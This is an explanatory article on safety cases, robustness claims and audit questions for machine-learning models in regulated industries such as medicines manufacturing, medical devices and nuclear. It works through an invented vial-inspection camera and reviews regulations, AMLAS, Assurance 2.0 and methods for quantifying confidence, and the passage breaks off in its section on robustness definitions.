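# Safety cases and audit questions for AI in physical and regulated processes: what counts as demonstrated robustness

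## AI in controlled processes and who reviews it

Factories, hospitals, vehicle makers and nuclear operators use machine-learning models to inspect products, read scans, steer cars and predict when equipment will fail. In most of these settings, someone outside the organisation has the legal power to question whether the model is safe and to act on the answer. The organisation replies with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Much of that argument concerns robustness, meaning that the system keeps a stated level of performance under stated deviations from the expected conditions. A camera that sorts good products from bad under new laboratory lamps may do worse under an ageing lamp on the production line, so a reviewer will want evidence of how it performs there.

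### How engineers train and test a model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To build one that judges photographs of products, engineers collect photographs and have people label each one "accept" or "reject". A training program then runs the photographs through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over many passes. Anything the model learns about cracks comes from the labelled examples, because nobody writes a description of what a crack looks like.

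Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the Austrian inspection and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, define the aim of such training as a model f with low risk R:

R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is the right answer and L is the penalty for the model's answer. The term p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes how likely each answer is to be right for that input. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the long-run share of wrong answers. Because R includes p(x), it depends on the setting as well as the model. R therefore changes when a model with the same weights is moved to a plant with different products or lamps.

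Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so engineers work with samples, which they divide into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the validation set to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set out of development and use it only to measure the finished model, by averaging the penalty L over the test examples. That average is a fair estimate of R if every example comes independently from the same unchanging process, an assumption that Schweighofer and colleagues spell out. If test photographs leak into training, or the process changes after the test, the estimate no longer describes the model in use.

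The word "validation" causes confusion because regulators and machine learning engineers use it differently. In medicines and device regulation, it means showing that a process or product works as intended. In machine learning, engineers use a validation set during development to choose between versions of a model, so the chosen version's good score on that set is weak evidence that it works. The glossary of PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing, therefore lists the term as "Validation dataset (in AI)".

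In ordinary inspection software, a programmer might write a rule that rejects any product with a dark line longer than 2 mm. An auditor can trace that rule to a requirement, read it in the code and test it with lines of 1.9 and 2.1 mm, then infer a good deal about every other length from those two results. A trained model contains no such rule, so correct answers at two lengths do not guarantee a correct answer at a third. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), traces the difficulty to two properties of current AI. Developers rarely specify the expected behaviour, and the route from input to decision is opaque. Both properties make it hard to analyse hazards in advance and limit what testing can achieve.

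An AI tool can perform badly even when its software has no fault. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug company whose AI tool read reports of production incidents and proposed a risk class for each. Quality staff approved every classification, and each looked reasonable alone. When the reviewers sorted several months of results by site, they found that one site had never received a "high" rating. That site did packaging, but the tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site. It rated incidents low or medium when the reports lacked words such as "sterile", including some incidents that deserved a high rating. No code review would have found this, because the problem came from which site had supplied the training data.

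### An invented example: the vial camera

In this invented example, a plant fills 100,000 glass vials of an injectable medicine a day, and 200 of them have a defect such as a crack, a badly seated stopper or a particle in the liquid. Inspectors check the vials by eye and catch 95% of the defective ones, removing 190 a day and missing 10. The plant wants to replace the inspectors with a camera and a model that accepts or rejects each vial. The model will be static, meaning its parameters stay frozen after approval.

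Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here. A model that accepts every vial is right 99,800 times out of 100,000, so it is 99.8% accurate but catches no defects. Inspectors who miss 10 defects and reject no good vials would score 99.99%. The plant therefore needs to measure both sensitivity, the share of defective vials that the model rejects, and specificity, the share of good vials that it accepts. Each percentage point of specificity lost means rejecting another 998 good vials a day.

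Under the draft Annex 22, the plant would have to set its acceptance criteria, the performance thresholds that the model must meet, before testing begins. PIC/S adds, under the heading "No decrease", that the plant should set these thresholds "at least as high" as what its existing process already achieves. The vial camera would therefore need a sensitivity of at least 95%, which means catching at least 190 of the 200 daily defects. The plant would also need to have measured its human inspectors' performance, including how many good vials they throw away. Many plants may not have these measurements.

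Defects are also so rare on this line that a random sample of 1,000 vials would contain about two defective ones, far too few to measure sensitivity. Adelard allows the test data to have a different mix from the training data, while Schweighofer and colleagues require independent samples from the conditions of use. The plant can meet both conditions by testing on a large collection of real defects and then weighting the results by how often each type occurs.

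### Who reviews, and with what power

| Reviewer | What it reviews | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines inspectors: national agencies in the EU, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US | Plants that make medicines | Can demand corrections and, in serious cases, stop production or sales |
| Notified bodies, organisations authorised in the EU to assess products before sale | Most medical devices above the lowest risk class, and some other products | Grant, refuse or withdraw the certificate that the maker needs |
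| FDA, in its role as device regulator | Medical devices for the US market | Clears, approves or refuses many devices before sale, and can order recalls |
| Nuclear regulators such as ONR | Licensed sites and their operators' safety cases | Can withhold permission for an activity or halt it |
| Aviation authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Aircraft designs, equipment and operators | Grant or refuse the approvals needed to fly |
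| Vehicle regulators | Vehicle types before sale in the EU; in the US, makers certify their own vehicles | EU authorities can refuse approval; the US regulator can order recalls |
| Private certifiers such as TÜV AUSTRIA | Systems that a client submits | Grant or withhold their own certificate, with no say over sale or use unless the law also designates them |

The timing of a review affects what evidence is available. A notified body examines a device before it is first sold, when the developers can still explain what they did. A medicines inspector may first see the vial camera two years after it went into use. The engineers who trained it may have left by then, in which case the inspector will have to judge from records.

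The reviewer's job also depends on whether the rules are prescriptive or goal-based. Under prescriptive rules, the reviewer checks that the organisation has done what the rules require, while goal-based rules set an outcome and leave the organisation to argue that its own method achieves it. In British nuclear regulation, the standard example of the goal-based kind, the operator of a licensed site must produce the safety case and ONR assesses it. Prescriptive rules are easier to check, but an organisation can satisfy every one of them and still run an unsafe system, particularly when the technology has changed since the rules were written. Goal-based rules adapt better but demand more of both sides, because the operator carries the burden of proof and the reviewer needs enough expertise to spot a weak argument.

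Most texts on AI mix prescriptive rules and goals. In the draft Annex 22, the instruction to keep no copies of test data outside a controlled repository is prescriptive, and an inspector can verify it in an afternoon. The instruction to choose "suitable, case dependent test metrics" is a goal, so the vial plant must explain why sensitivity and specificity suit its line, not just state that it has chosen some metrics.

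### The main texts in December 2026

**Annex 22** would be the first annex on AI in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standard that European medicines inspectors apply. The inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4* (2025). PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, joins medicines inspectorates from many countries and would adopt the same text. The draft covers machine-learning models in critical applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It is limited to static models that give the same output for the same input, but EMA is now reconsidering that limit, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The vial camera falls within the draft's scope, and the draft uses "accept" and "reject"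 decisions as its example of classification. A medicine manufacturer that bought the camera from a supplier would still have to hold and review the documentation, whoever trained the model.

The annex is not yet in force. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, and Bhandari still described the text as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. EMA scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert evidence, with a closed session for the drafting group on the second day, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*. Under their work plan, the inspectors are to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the target for publication. Until then, a manufacturer can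 treat the draft as a good forecast of inspectors' questions, though its wording may change.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. It sets no figures. Technical standards are meant to supply them, but those standards are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements from their original date of 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as biometrics and employment (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I). If a maker lawfully sold at least one unit of a type before the relevant date, later units of that type stay exempt unless the design changes significantly.

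For medical devices, the review route is fairly clear. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026) describes device law as the specific rule and the AI Act as the general rule that applies alongside it. A notified body that assesses a high-risk device will check the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. Notified bodies already working under device law must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

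The vial camera is harder to classify. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product on the Annex I list, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess that product. Medicines are not on the list, but machinery is, and an automatic inspection machine counts as machinery. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Four months before the Omnibus, Chakraborty and Setty classed a maintenance-prediction module for a factory vision system as a safety component because its failure could let faulty devices through. By the same reasoning, labelling the vial camera "quality control" would not be enough to exempt it, because a missed crack can let bacteria into an injection.

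Article 15 would not apply directly to the camera even if the camera were found to be high-risk. The European Union has moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Annex 22 is the text for this plant to prepare for first. The plant should still record its reasoning on the AI Act, because a reviewer may reach a different conclusion about the safety component.

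**FDA device guidance.** In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It lists what a maker should include in an application to market a device, including descriptions of the data and model development, performance testing, and plans for monitoring after sale. Neither draft nor final FDA guidance binds makers, but it describes what the agency's reviewers expect, and a maker who departs from it has to justify the alternative. The guidance covers medical devices. The vial camera is part of a medicines line, so the FDA's drug inspectors would review it instead.

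Adelard's March 2026 report on AI in the nuclear industry is a commissioned study that operators don't have to follow. It builds on earlier work, including a 2020 review of British nuclear regulation, a 2023 trial of AI safety cases in a regulatory sandbox, and a September 2024 joint paper by the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators. Its main recommendation is to analyse the whole system around the AI, including operators and monitoring equipment, before analysing the AI component. For the vial line, this would mean starting with how a cracked vial could reach a patient and listing everything that might stop it, including the camera.

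The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a concept paper in 2024 with guidance for machine-learning applications that assist or work alongside people, and in late 2025 it consulted on a first set of detailed specifications. The AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that the Omnibus adds the same paragraph to seven articles of the civil aviation regulation, requiring the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. Aviation keeps its own authorities and conformity assessment. For road vehicles, Adelard lists ISO/PAS 8800:2024, an international specification on AI safety that manufacturers can use to build their safety argument.

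### Two lists of audit questions

These texts mostly state what an organisation must achieve. Two published lists come closer to what an auditor will ask across the table.

Team-NB and IG-NB, the European and German associations of notified bodies, wrote the questionnaire *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) after the Medical Device Coordination Group, the EU committee of national device authorities, asked in August 2022 for common guidance to manufacturers. IG-NB had drafted the earlier versions alone. The questionnaire states that it is neither complete nor mandatory, and presents its questions as what the two associations consider best practice. In practice it carries more weight than this suggests, because notified bodies grant the certificates and most questions cite the relevant clauses of device law or standards. Manufacturers must meet the legal requirements it cites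 even if they ignore the questionnaire itself. Version 1.1, of December 2024, was still active in the list of position papers that Team-NB (2026) updated on 30 June. It leaves the specific requirements of the AI Act to a later revision.

Most of its questions begin "Does the manufacturer" because the authors believe that only control of the whole life cycle can make an AI device safe, so they direct their requirements at processes. They ask, for instance, whether the manufacturer has compared AI with alternative methods, and whether it has analysed the risk from inputs that do not meet the specified format. A manufacturer can answer "yes" to many of these questions with only a written procedure, and a reviewer should not treat that answer as evidence that the device works. Other questions require results from the product, such as the one about evidence that a device performs properly when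 lay people use it.

The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe in their white paper, starts from the product. The company has developed it since 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The Software Competence Center Hagenberg joined in 2022, and in 2023 the partnership led to a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI. The catalogue has three parts: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. At its centre stands a demand for three things:

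- a precise statistical definition of the operating domain, meaning the inputs and conditions for which the model is meant to work, including how often each occurs
- minimum performance requirements set according to risk
- a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from that domain

The auditors then examine the process: the development team's competence, data collection, modelling, and monitoring in operation.

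The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue is a private scheme, and the company has a commercial interest in it because it sells audits based on it. The white paper presents the catalogue as a translation of the AI Act's obligations into testable criteria. However, a private certificate does not confer a presumption of conformity under the Act, which comes from harmonised standards or common specifications. The catalogue is valuable because TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have used it on several AI systems in production and revised it afterwards. The white paper lists the faults they kept finding: leakage of test data into development, poorly defined domains, neglected biases and missing controls on changes in the data.

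Neither list binds the vial plant, which makes medicines rather than devices and has hired no private certifier, but the questions in both are still relevant to it. An input outside the specified format could be a photograph blurred by vibration, or a vial from a new glass supplier with a slightly different tint. A medicines inspector has good reason to ask what the camera does with either.

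## The safety case: claims, arguments and evidence

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case, which requires it to have a structure and a body of evidence and to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Some engineers prefer the broader term "assurance case", which also covers properties such as security.

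The safety case is easy to confuse with an organisation's other safety documents. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an American research review, lists hazard analysis, testing, safety cases and compliance documents as separate items. In the invented vial example, the plant's risk register would list "cracked vial reaches a patient" with its likelihood, its severity and the controls against it. The test report would record that the camera rejected 291 of 300 defective vials. A compliance checklist would tick off each clause of the draft Annex 22. The safety case would cite these documents as evidence and explain, as none of them does, why a good result in a test room is a reason to expect few cracked vials to leave the production line.

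Reasoning beyond test results is most needed where failures are rare and severe. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of airliners, where a critical failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours of testing without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another n hours without one. A billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. If the engineers already have good reason to be 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, the same n hours support a prediction about ten times as long. A safety case sets out such reasons so that others can check them.

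### Origins

*Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the safety case to the Windscale fire of 1957, Britain's most serious nuclear accident, after which the government wrote new safety regulations. On 6 July 1988 a gas leak on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and British regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Operators then had to work out the hazards of their own platforms and justify their precautions, instead of only following detailed rules.

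*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) reports that engineers introduced the "structured safety case" in the 1970s, with an explicit argument for how design, checks and tests combine to make a system safe. In the 1990s they began to organise the argument around claims, and notations for drawing it appeared.

### How the parts fit together

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects a claim to the evidence or smaller claims that support it.

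Many industries draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which is how the author splits a goal into smaller ones, and a circle holds a reference to evidence. Rounded boxes hold the context in which a goal applies, and ovals marked A or J hold assumptions and justifications. Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it. A small diamond under a box means that its support is still missing.

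For the invented vial camera, one rectangle might read "The camera rejects at least 95% of defective vials on this line". A context box beside it would point to a description of the line, its lamps and its products. The strategy below the rectangle would be to address each type of defect separately, with one goal each for cracks, stoppers and particles. Each goal would have a circle pointing to test results. An oval marked A would state the assumption that these are the only three types. If the medicine can also become cloudy, that assumption is false and the argument has a gap. Because the assumption has its own oval, a reviewer can find and question it without reading the test reports.

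Bloomfield and Rushby separate what someone measured from what the measurement means. "The camera rejected 291 of 300 defective vials in the March test" is a measured claim, and a reviewer can check it against the records. "The camera will reject at least 95% of defective vials in production" is the useful claim. Inferring the second from the first requires a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the inference to be valid. Here the side-claim is that the 300 vials and the test conditions are representative of production. Many weak cases have sound measurements but no support for the side-claim.

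Evidence should also distinguish between a claim and its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how likely it would be if c were false. One measure of this, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose the supplier of the vial camera reports a high score on its own demonstration photographs. A good model would achieve this with a probability of perhaps 0.95, but a model that fails on the plant's line might do so with a probability of 0.80. The measure is then 0.09, so the score is almost worthless as evidence. A pass on real defects from the plant's own line might have a probability of 0.90 for the good model and 0.05 for the bad one, which gives 0.89. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high"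 to numbers, but it is still useful for an auditor to ask whether a bad model would also have passed the test.

### AMLAS: six stages for a machine-learning component

The University of York's AMLAS method links the safety case to the steps of building a model. It mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment, so it suits the vial camera. Developers work through the method's stages as they build the model, and return to earlier stages when later results make that necessary.

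| Stage | What the developer must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Safety requirements for the component, drawn from the hazards of the whole system, with descriptions of the system and its environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements for the model, and evidence that they capture the stage 1 requirements |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements with a justification, the data sets, a log of how the team generated them, and validation results |
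| 4. Model learning | The model, a log of design decisions and reasons, and internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Results on data that played no part in development, and a justification of those data |
| 6. Model deployment | A log of assumptions about hardware, software and inputs, a check of the actual platform, and integration test results |

At the end of each AMLAS stage, the developer fills in an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of the system. AMLAS divides data differently from most machine-learning texts. Its "development data" include the training and validation sets, and developers use its "internal test data" to choose between candidate models. Its "verification data" correspond to the usual test set.

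Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the stages with a car that must recognise stop signs. Stage 1 yields three requirements: detect a sign in 95% of video frames where one is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. In stage 2 the developers translate these into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. They must then show that a model with this score meets all three requirements. An auditor should look closely at this step, because the score can stay above 0.90 when the model misses more signs but makes smaller position errors.

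To meet the robustness requirement, the score must hold across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 possible combinations, and stage 3 requires data for every viable one. In the example, the developers have too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They also find German road signs in data meant for British roads and remove those that don't apply. They accept pictures from a different camera because it has the same resolution and comparable performance. The vial plant would need better evidence than that, such as photographs of the same vials from both cameras.

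In stage 5 the testers look for realistic but difficult cases, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. In stage 6 the team moves the model to the car's computer, which stores its weights less precisely, so they repeat the verification tests there. Similarly, testing the vial camera's model on the engineers' workstation gives only weak evidence about the model that the plant installs.

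Teams have applied AMLAS to treatment recommendations for sepsis, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. Clinical use of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard the designers had not foreseen. The model could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to return to the hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

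### The premises of the vial argument

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater gives a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the premises are true.

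The top claim of the invented vial case is that the camera and its model are acceptably safe for accepting or rejecting filled vials on this line, under the plant's stated conditions. This claim depends on six premises, each given here with a defeater an auditor might raise.

1. The hazard is identified: the plant has found every way in which the camera could help a defective vial reach a patient. *Defeater:* the model recognises a cracked vial, but the conveyor slips and the reject arm removes the vial next to it. The hazard analysis covered only wrong decisions by the model.
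2. The requirement is right: a camera that catches at least 95% of defective vials is acceptably safe. *Defeater:* suppose 10 of the 200 daily defective vials are cracked. A model could miss all 10, catch the other 190 and score exactly 95%. The human inspectors also miss 10 a day, but theirs may include few cracks.
3. The data fit the domain: the training and test photographs represent the vials, defects and lighting on the line. *Defeater:* staff made most of the cracked vials by striking good ones with a tool, and these cracks are longer and easier to see than those that form during filling.
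4. The model meets the requirement: it reaches every acceptance criterion on the test set. *Defeater:* after a disappointing first result, the engineers adjusted the model and repeated the test on the same vials.
5. Errors are contained: other safeguards catch enough of the defective vials that the model accepts. *Defeater:* the plant relies on a leak test further down the line, which finds cracks but cannot find a particle in the liquid.
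6. The conditions persist: the lamps, glass and products stay as they were in the tests, or the plant notices a change and responds. *Defeater:* the plant watches only the daily number of rejected vials. An ageing lamp hides two or three faint cracks a day, too few to stand out from ordinary variation.

The slipping conveyor rebuts premise 1, because it shows the plant has missed a hazard. The repeated test undermines the evidence for premise 4. The example of the 10 cracked vials undercuts the step from "95% of defects" to "acceptably safe". The plant could answer this last objection by setting a separate threshold for each type of defect.

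The top claim needs all six premises, so a strong result on one cannot make up for the failure of another. It also needs a side-claim that the six are enough. A reviewer could challenge that side-claim because none of the six covers deliberate tampering with the camera's settings. AMLAS helps most with premises 2, 3 and 4. Its opening argument assumes that the wider safety process has already set the right requirements for the component, so a plant that followed AMLAS alone would leave premise 1 without support. Premise 5 also depends mainly on the rest of the line.

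Premise 6 limits how long the evidence stays valid. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical AI systems, warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. After a change of camera lens, premises 3 and 4 could therefore also need to be checked again.

### Doubts and how to settle them

Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International developed Assurance 2.0. Their method sets a high standard for accepting a safety case, which they call indefeasibility. Assessors must have looked for every credible doubt and be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Some doubts may stay open if someone has examined and consciously accepted them.

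Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are true. They argue that if the lower claims only suggest the parent claim, a premise is missing and the gap may hide a safety flaw. While the argument is unfinished, its author can mark the gap with a side-claim that reads "something missing here".

This standard is hard for machine learning to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their 2024 paper mainly for conventional systems and expect "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, which engineers do not have for a large neural network. The National Academies say that a learned component's data serve as its specification, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on assuming that an input between two training examples gets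 an answer between theirs. For the vial camera, the step from test photographs to future vials needs an explicit side-claim of this kind, with its own evidence. Lee and colleagues see further difficulties with generative AI, because developers discover some capabilities only after training and suppliers may update a model without notice. A static model under the plant's own control avoids unannounced updates.

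A safety case's author can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument to remove it, or accepting it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a published claim that monitoring would detect all novel cyberattacks within a day. The original case left one defeater to this claim unresolved. If such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the case has failed. Assurance 2.0 gives no general threshold for "significant", so the organisation must set and defend one for its own risks.

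Authors can also make a safety case look thorough by listing easy objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording each defeater's severity, the reason for it and the assumptions behind it. These details matter most when the author dismisses a doubt, because they let a reviewer check the reasoning.

Counting defeaters is a poor substitute for judging how much each one matters. John Goodenough and colleagues proposed writing confidence as x|y, where x of y defeaters have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this measure, called Baconian probability, does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. In the vial example, a score of 19|20 would look reassuring even if the one unresolved defeater were that nobody had tested the camera on real cracks.

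### Confidence as a number

Some engineers assign each claim a probability of being true. The simplest method is to multiply the probabilities, which assumes that the claims are independent. If the vial plant's engineers were 95% confident in each of their six premises, they would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%, confident in all six. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts. Six doubts of 5% make 30%, which leaves at least 70% confidence even if the premises are not independent.

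In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, stopped recommending these two rules for general use. The rules produce low figures for almost any large argument, whatever its structure. Their new method depends on why a claim has several supports:

- If two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, the doubts multiply. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from code analysis, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If the assessors are only 90% confident that the two kinds really are independent and sufficient, the result falls to about 89.5%.
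- If each support covers a separate part of the risk, assessors take a weighted average. With 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk in three parts, and confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in them, the result is 90.5%.

They still use the product for some arguments in which every step has to work. The six vial premises resemble such an argument, so an average would be misleading because excellent test results would hide a missing hazard analysis.

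Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway made the best-known criticism of such calculations. They examined 12 published methods, altered the methods' own examples and obtained implausible results from all 12. When they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% in one example, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. In another group of examples, combining a very weak claim with 19 strong ones concealed its weakness.

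Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method comes after a separate check of the logic. Assessors would reject an argument whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete, so they would never calculate a figure for it. This answers the extreme examples but is less help with a claim that assessors believe at 70%. One team might pass that claim and another reject it, and the doubt about it would barely change an average of 20 claims. An auditor who receives a single overall percentage should therefore ask for the confidence in each premise and the reasons for the lowest one.

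### Updating confidence in operation

A safety case can become out of date while the system runs. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose changing the confidence in a claim as results arrive. They divide the opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures:

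b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The researchers' example is a model that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In tests before use, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then raised the uncertainty because the formula does not account for doubts about the quality of the test data.

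In a driving simulator, a monitor examines the model's output in groups of ten video frames. A frame counts as a violation if the model misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A group without violations raises belief slightly, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. The researchers chose this rule over standard Bayesian updating so that confidence would respond quickly to danger. In one run, belief dropped when the model misjudged several cones, probably because some hid others, and then recovered slowly.

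The simulator stores the position of every cone, so the monitor can count the misses. The vial plant has no record of which accepted vials are defective. People would have to re-inspect a sample, and defects are so rare that a small sample would contain almost none. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although consecutive frames often show the same scene. Herd and Heinemann leave that problem to future work. Their update changes only the recorded confidence, so a plant could use it with a static model.

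### The objection that authors look only for support

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft type, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

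Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general objection in 2011. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) summarises her as arguing that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. Leveson wants developers to try to show when a system can become unsafe. An author who has to show that a system is safe has little reason to look for those conditions, and may also have a deadline and a customer who wants approval.

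Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence but note that reviewers usually arrive late, when changes are expensive. They propose a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. The team succeeds if it finds one strong defeater. At the invented vial plant, staff from another site could spend a week trying to get defective vials past the camera. But the reviewers need real independence and enough time. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave criticised the company for endorsing the work without checking it properly.

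Written records of doubt also help auditors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that safety engineers all question their own arguments but often leave the doubts implicit. If the vial engineers write down that the model failed on tinted glass and explain what they did about it, an auditor can judge the explanation. If the file contains only successes, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone looked for failures.

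Eliminative argumentation comes closest to what Leveson asks for, because it builds the whole argument around doubts. The author states a claim, lists the reasons it might be false (called defeaters), and gains confidence only by eliminating them. The result still depends on who writes the list, since an author who cannot imagine the conveyor slipping will not include it. This is a good reason to let operators, maintenance staff and outsiders add defeaters.

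### Do safety cases improve safety?

Nobody has shown conclusively that safety cases improve safety. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) reports two explanations from Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli. Organisations mostly use safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so there are too few accidents for a meaningful statistical comparison. Industries also develop safety cases in very different ways, which makes it hard to say exactly what a study would be testing.

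Comparing accidents before and after a new law would not settle the matter either. Cullen's report on Piper Alpha contained 106 recommendations, and Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so any later improvement could have come from those changes. The published uses of AMLAS show that teams can apply it, but they do not compare accident rates with and without it. A more practical experiment would be to plant known faults in safety cases and count how many of the faults reviewers find with and without a written list of defeaters.

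## What robustness means and how to state it as a testable claim

The claims in a safety case need to be precise enough for a test to prove them false. "The vial camera is robust" is too vague, because if the camera failed under a dim lamp, its maker could say the claim was never meant to cover dim lamps. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers use "robust" in several senses, so the organisation has to choose one and write it down.

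### Definitions in use

For TÜV AUSTRIA's audits, Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness as maintaining a certain level of performance under deviations from the application domain, their term for the operating domain. The organisation under audit still has to specify the level and the deviations.

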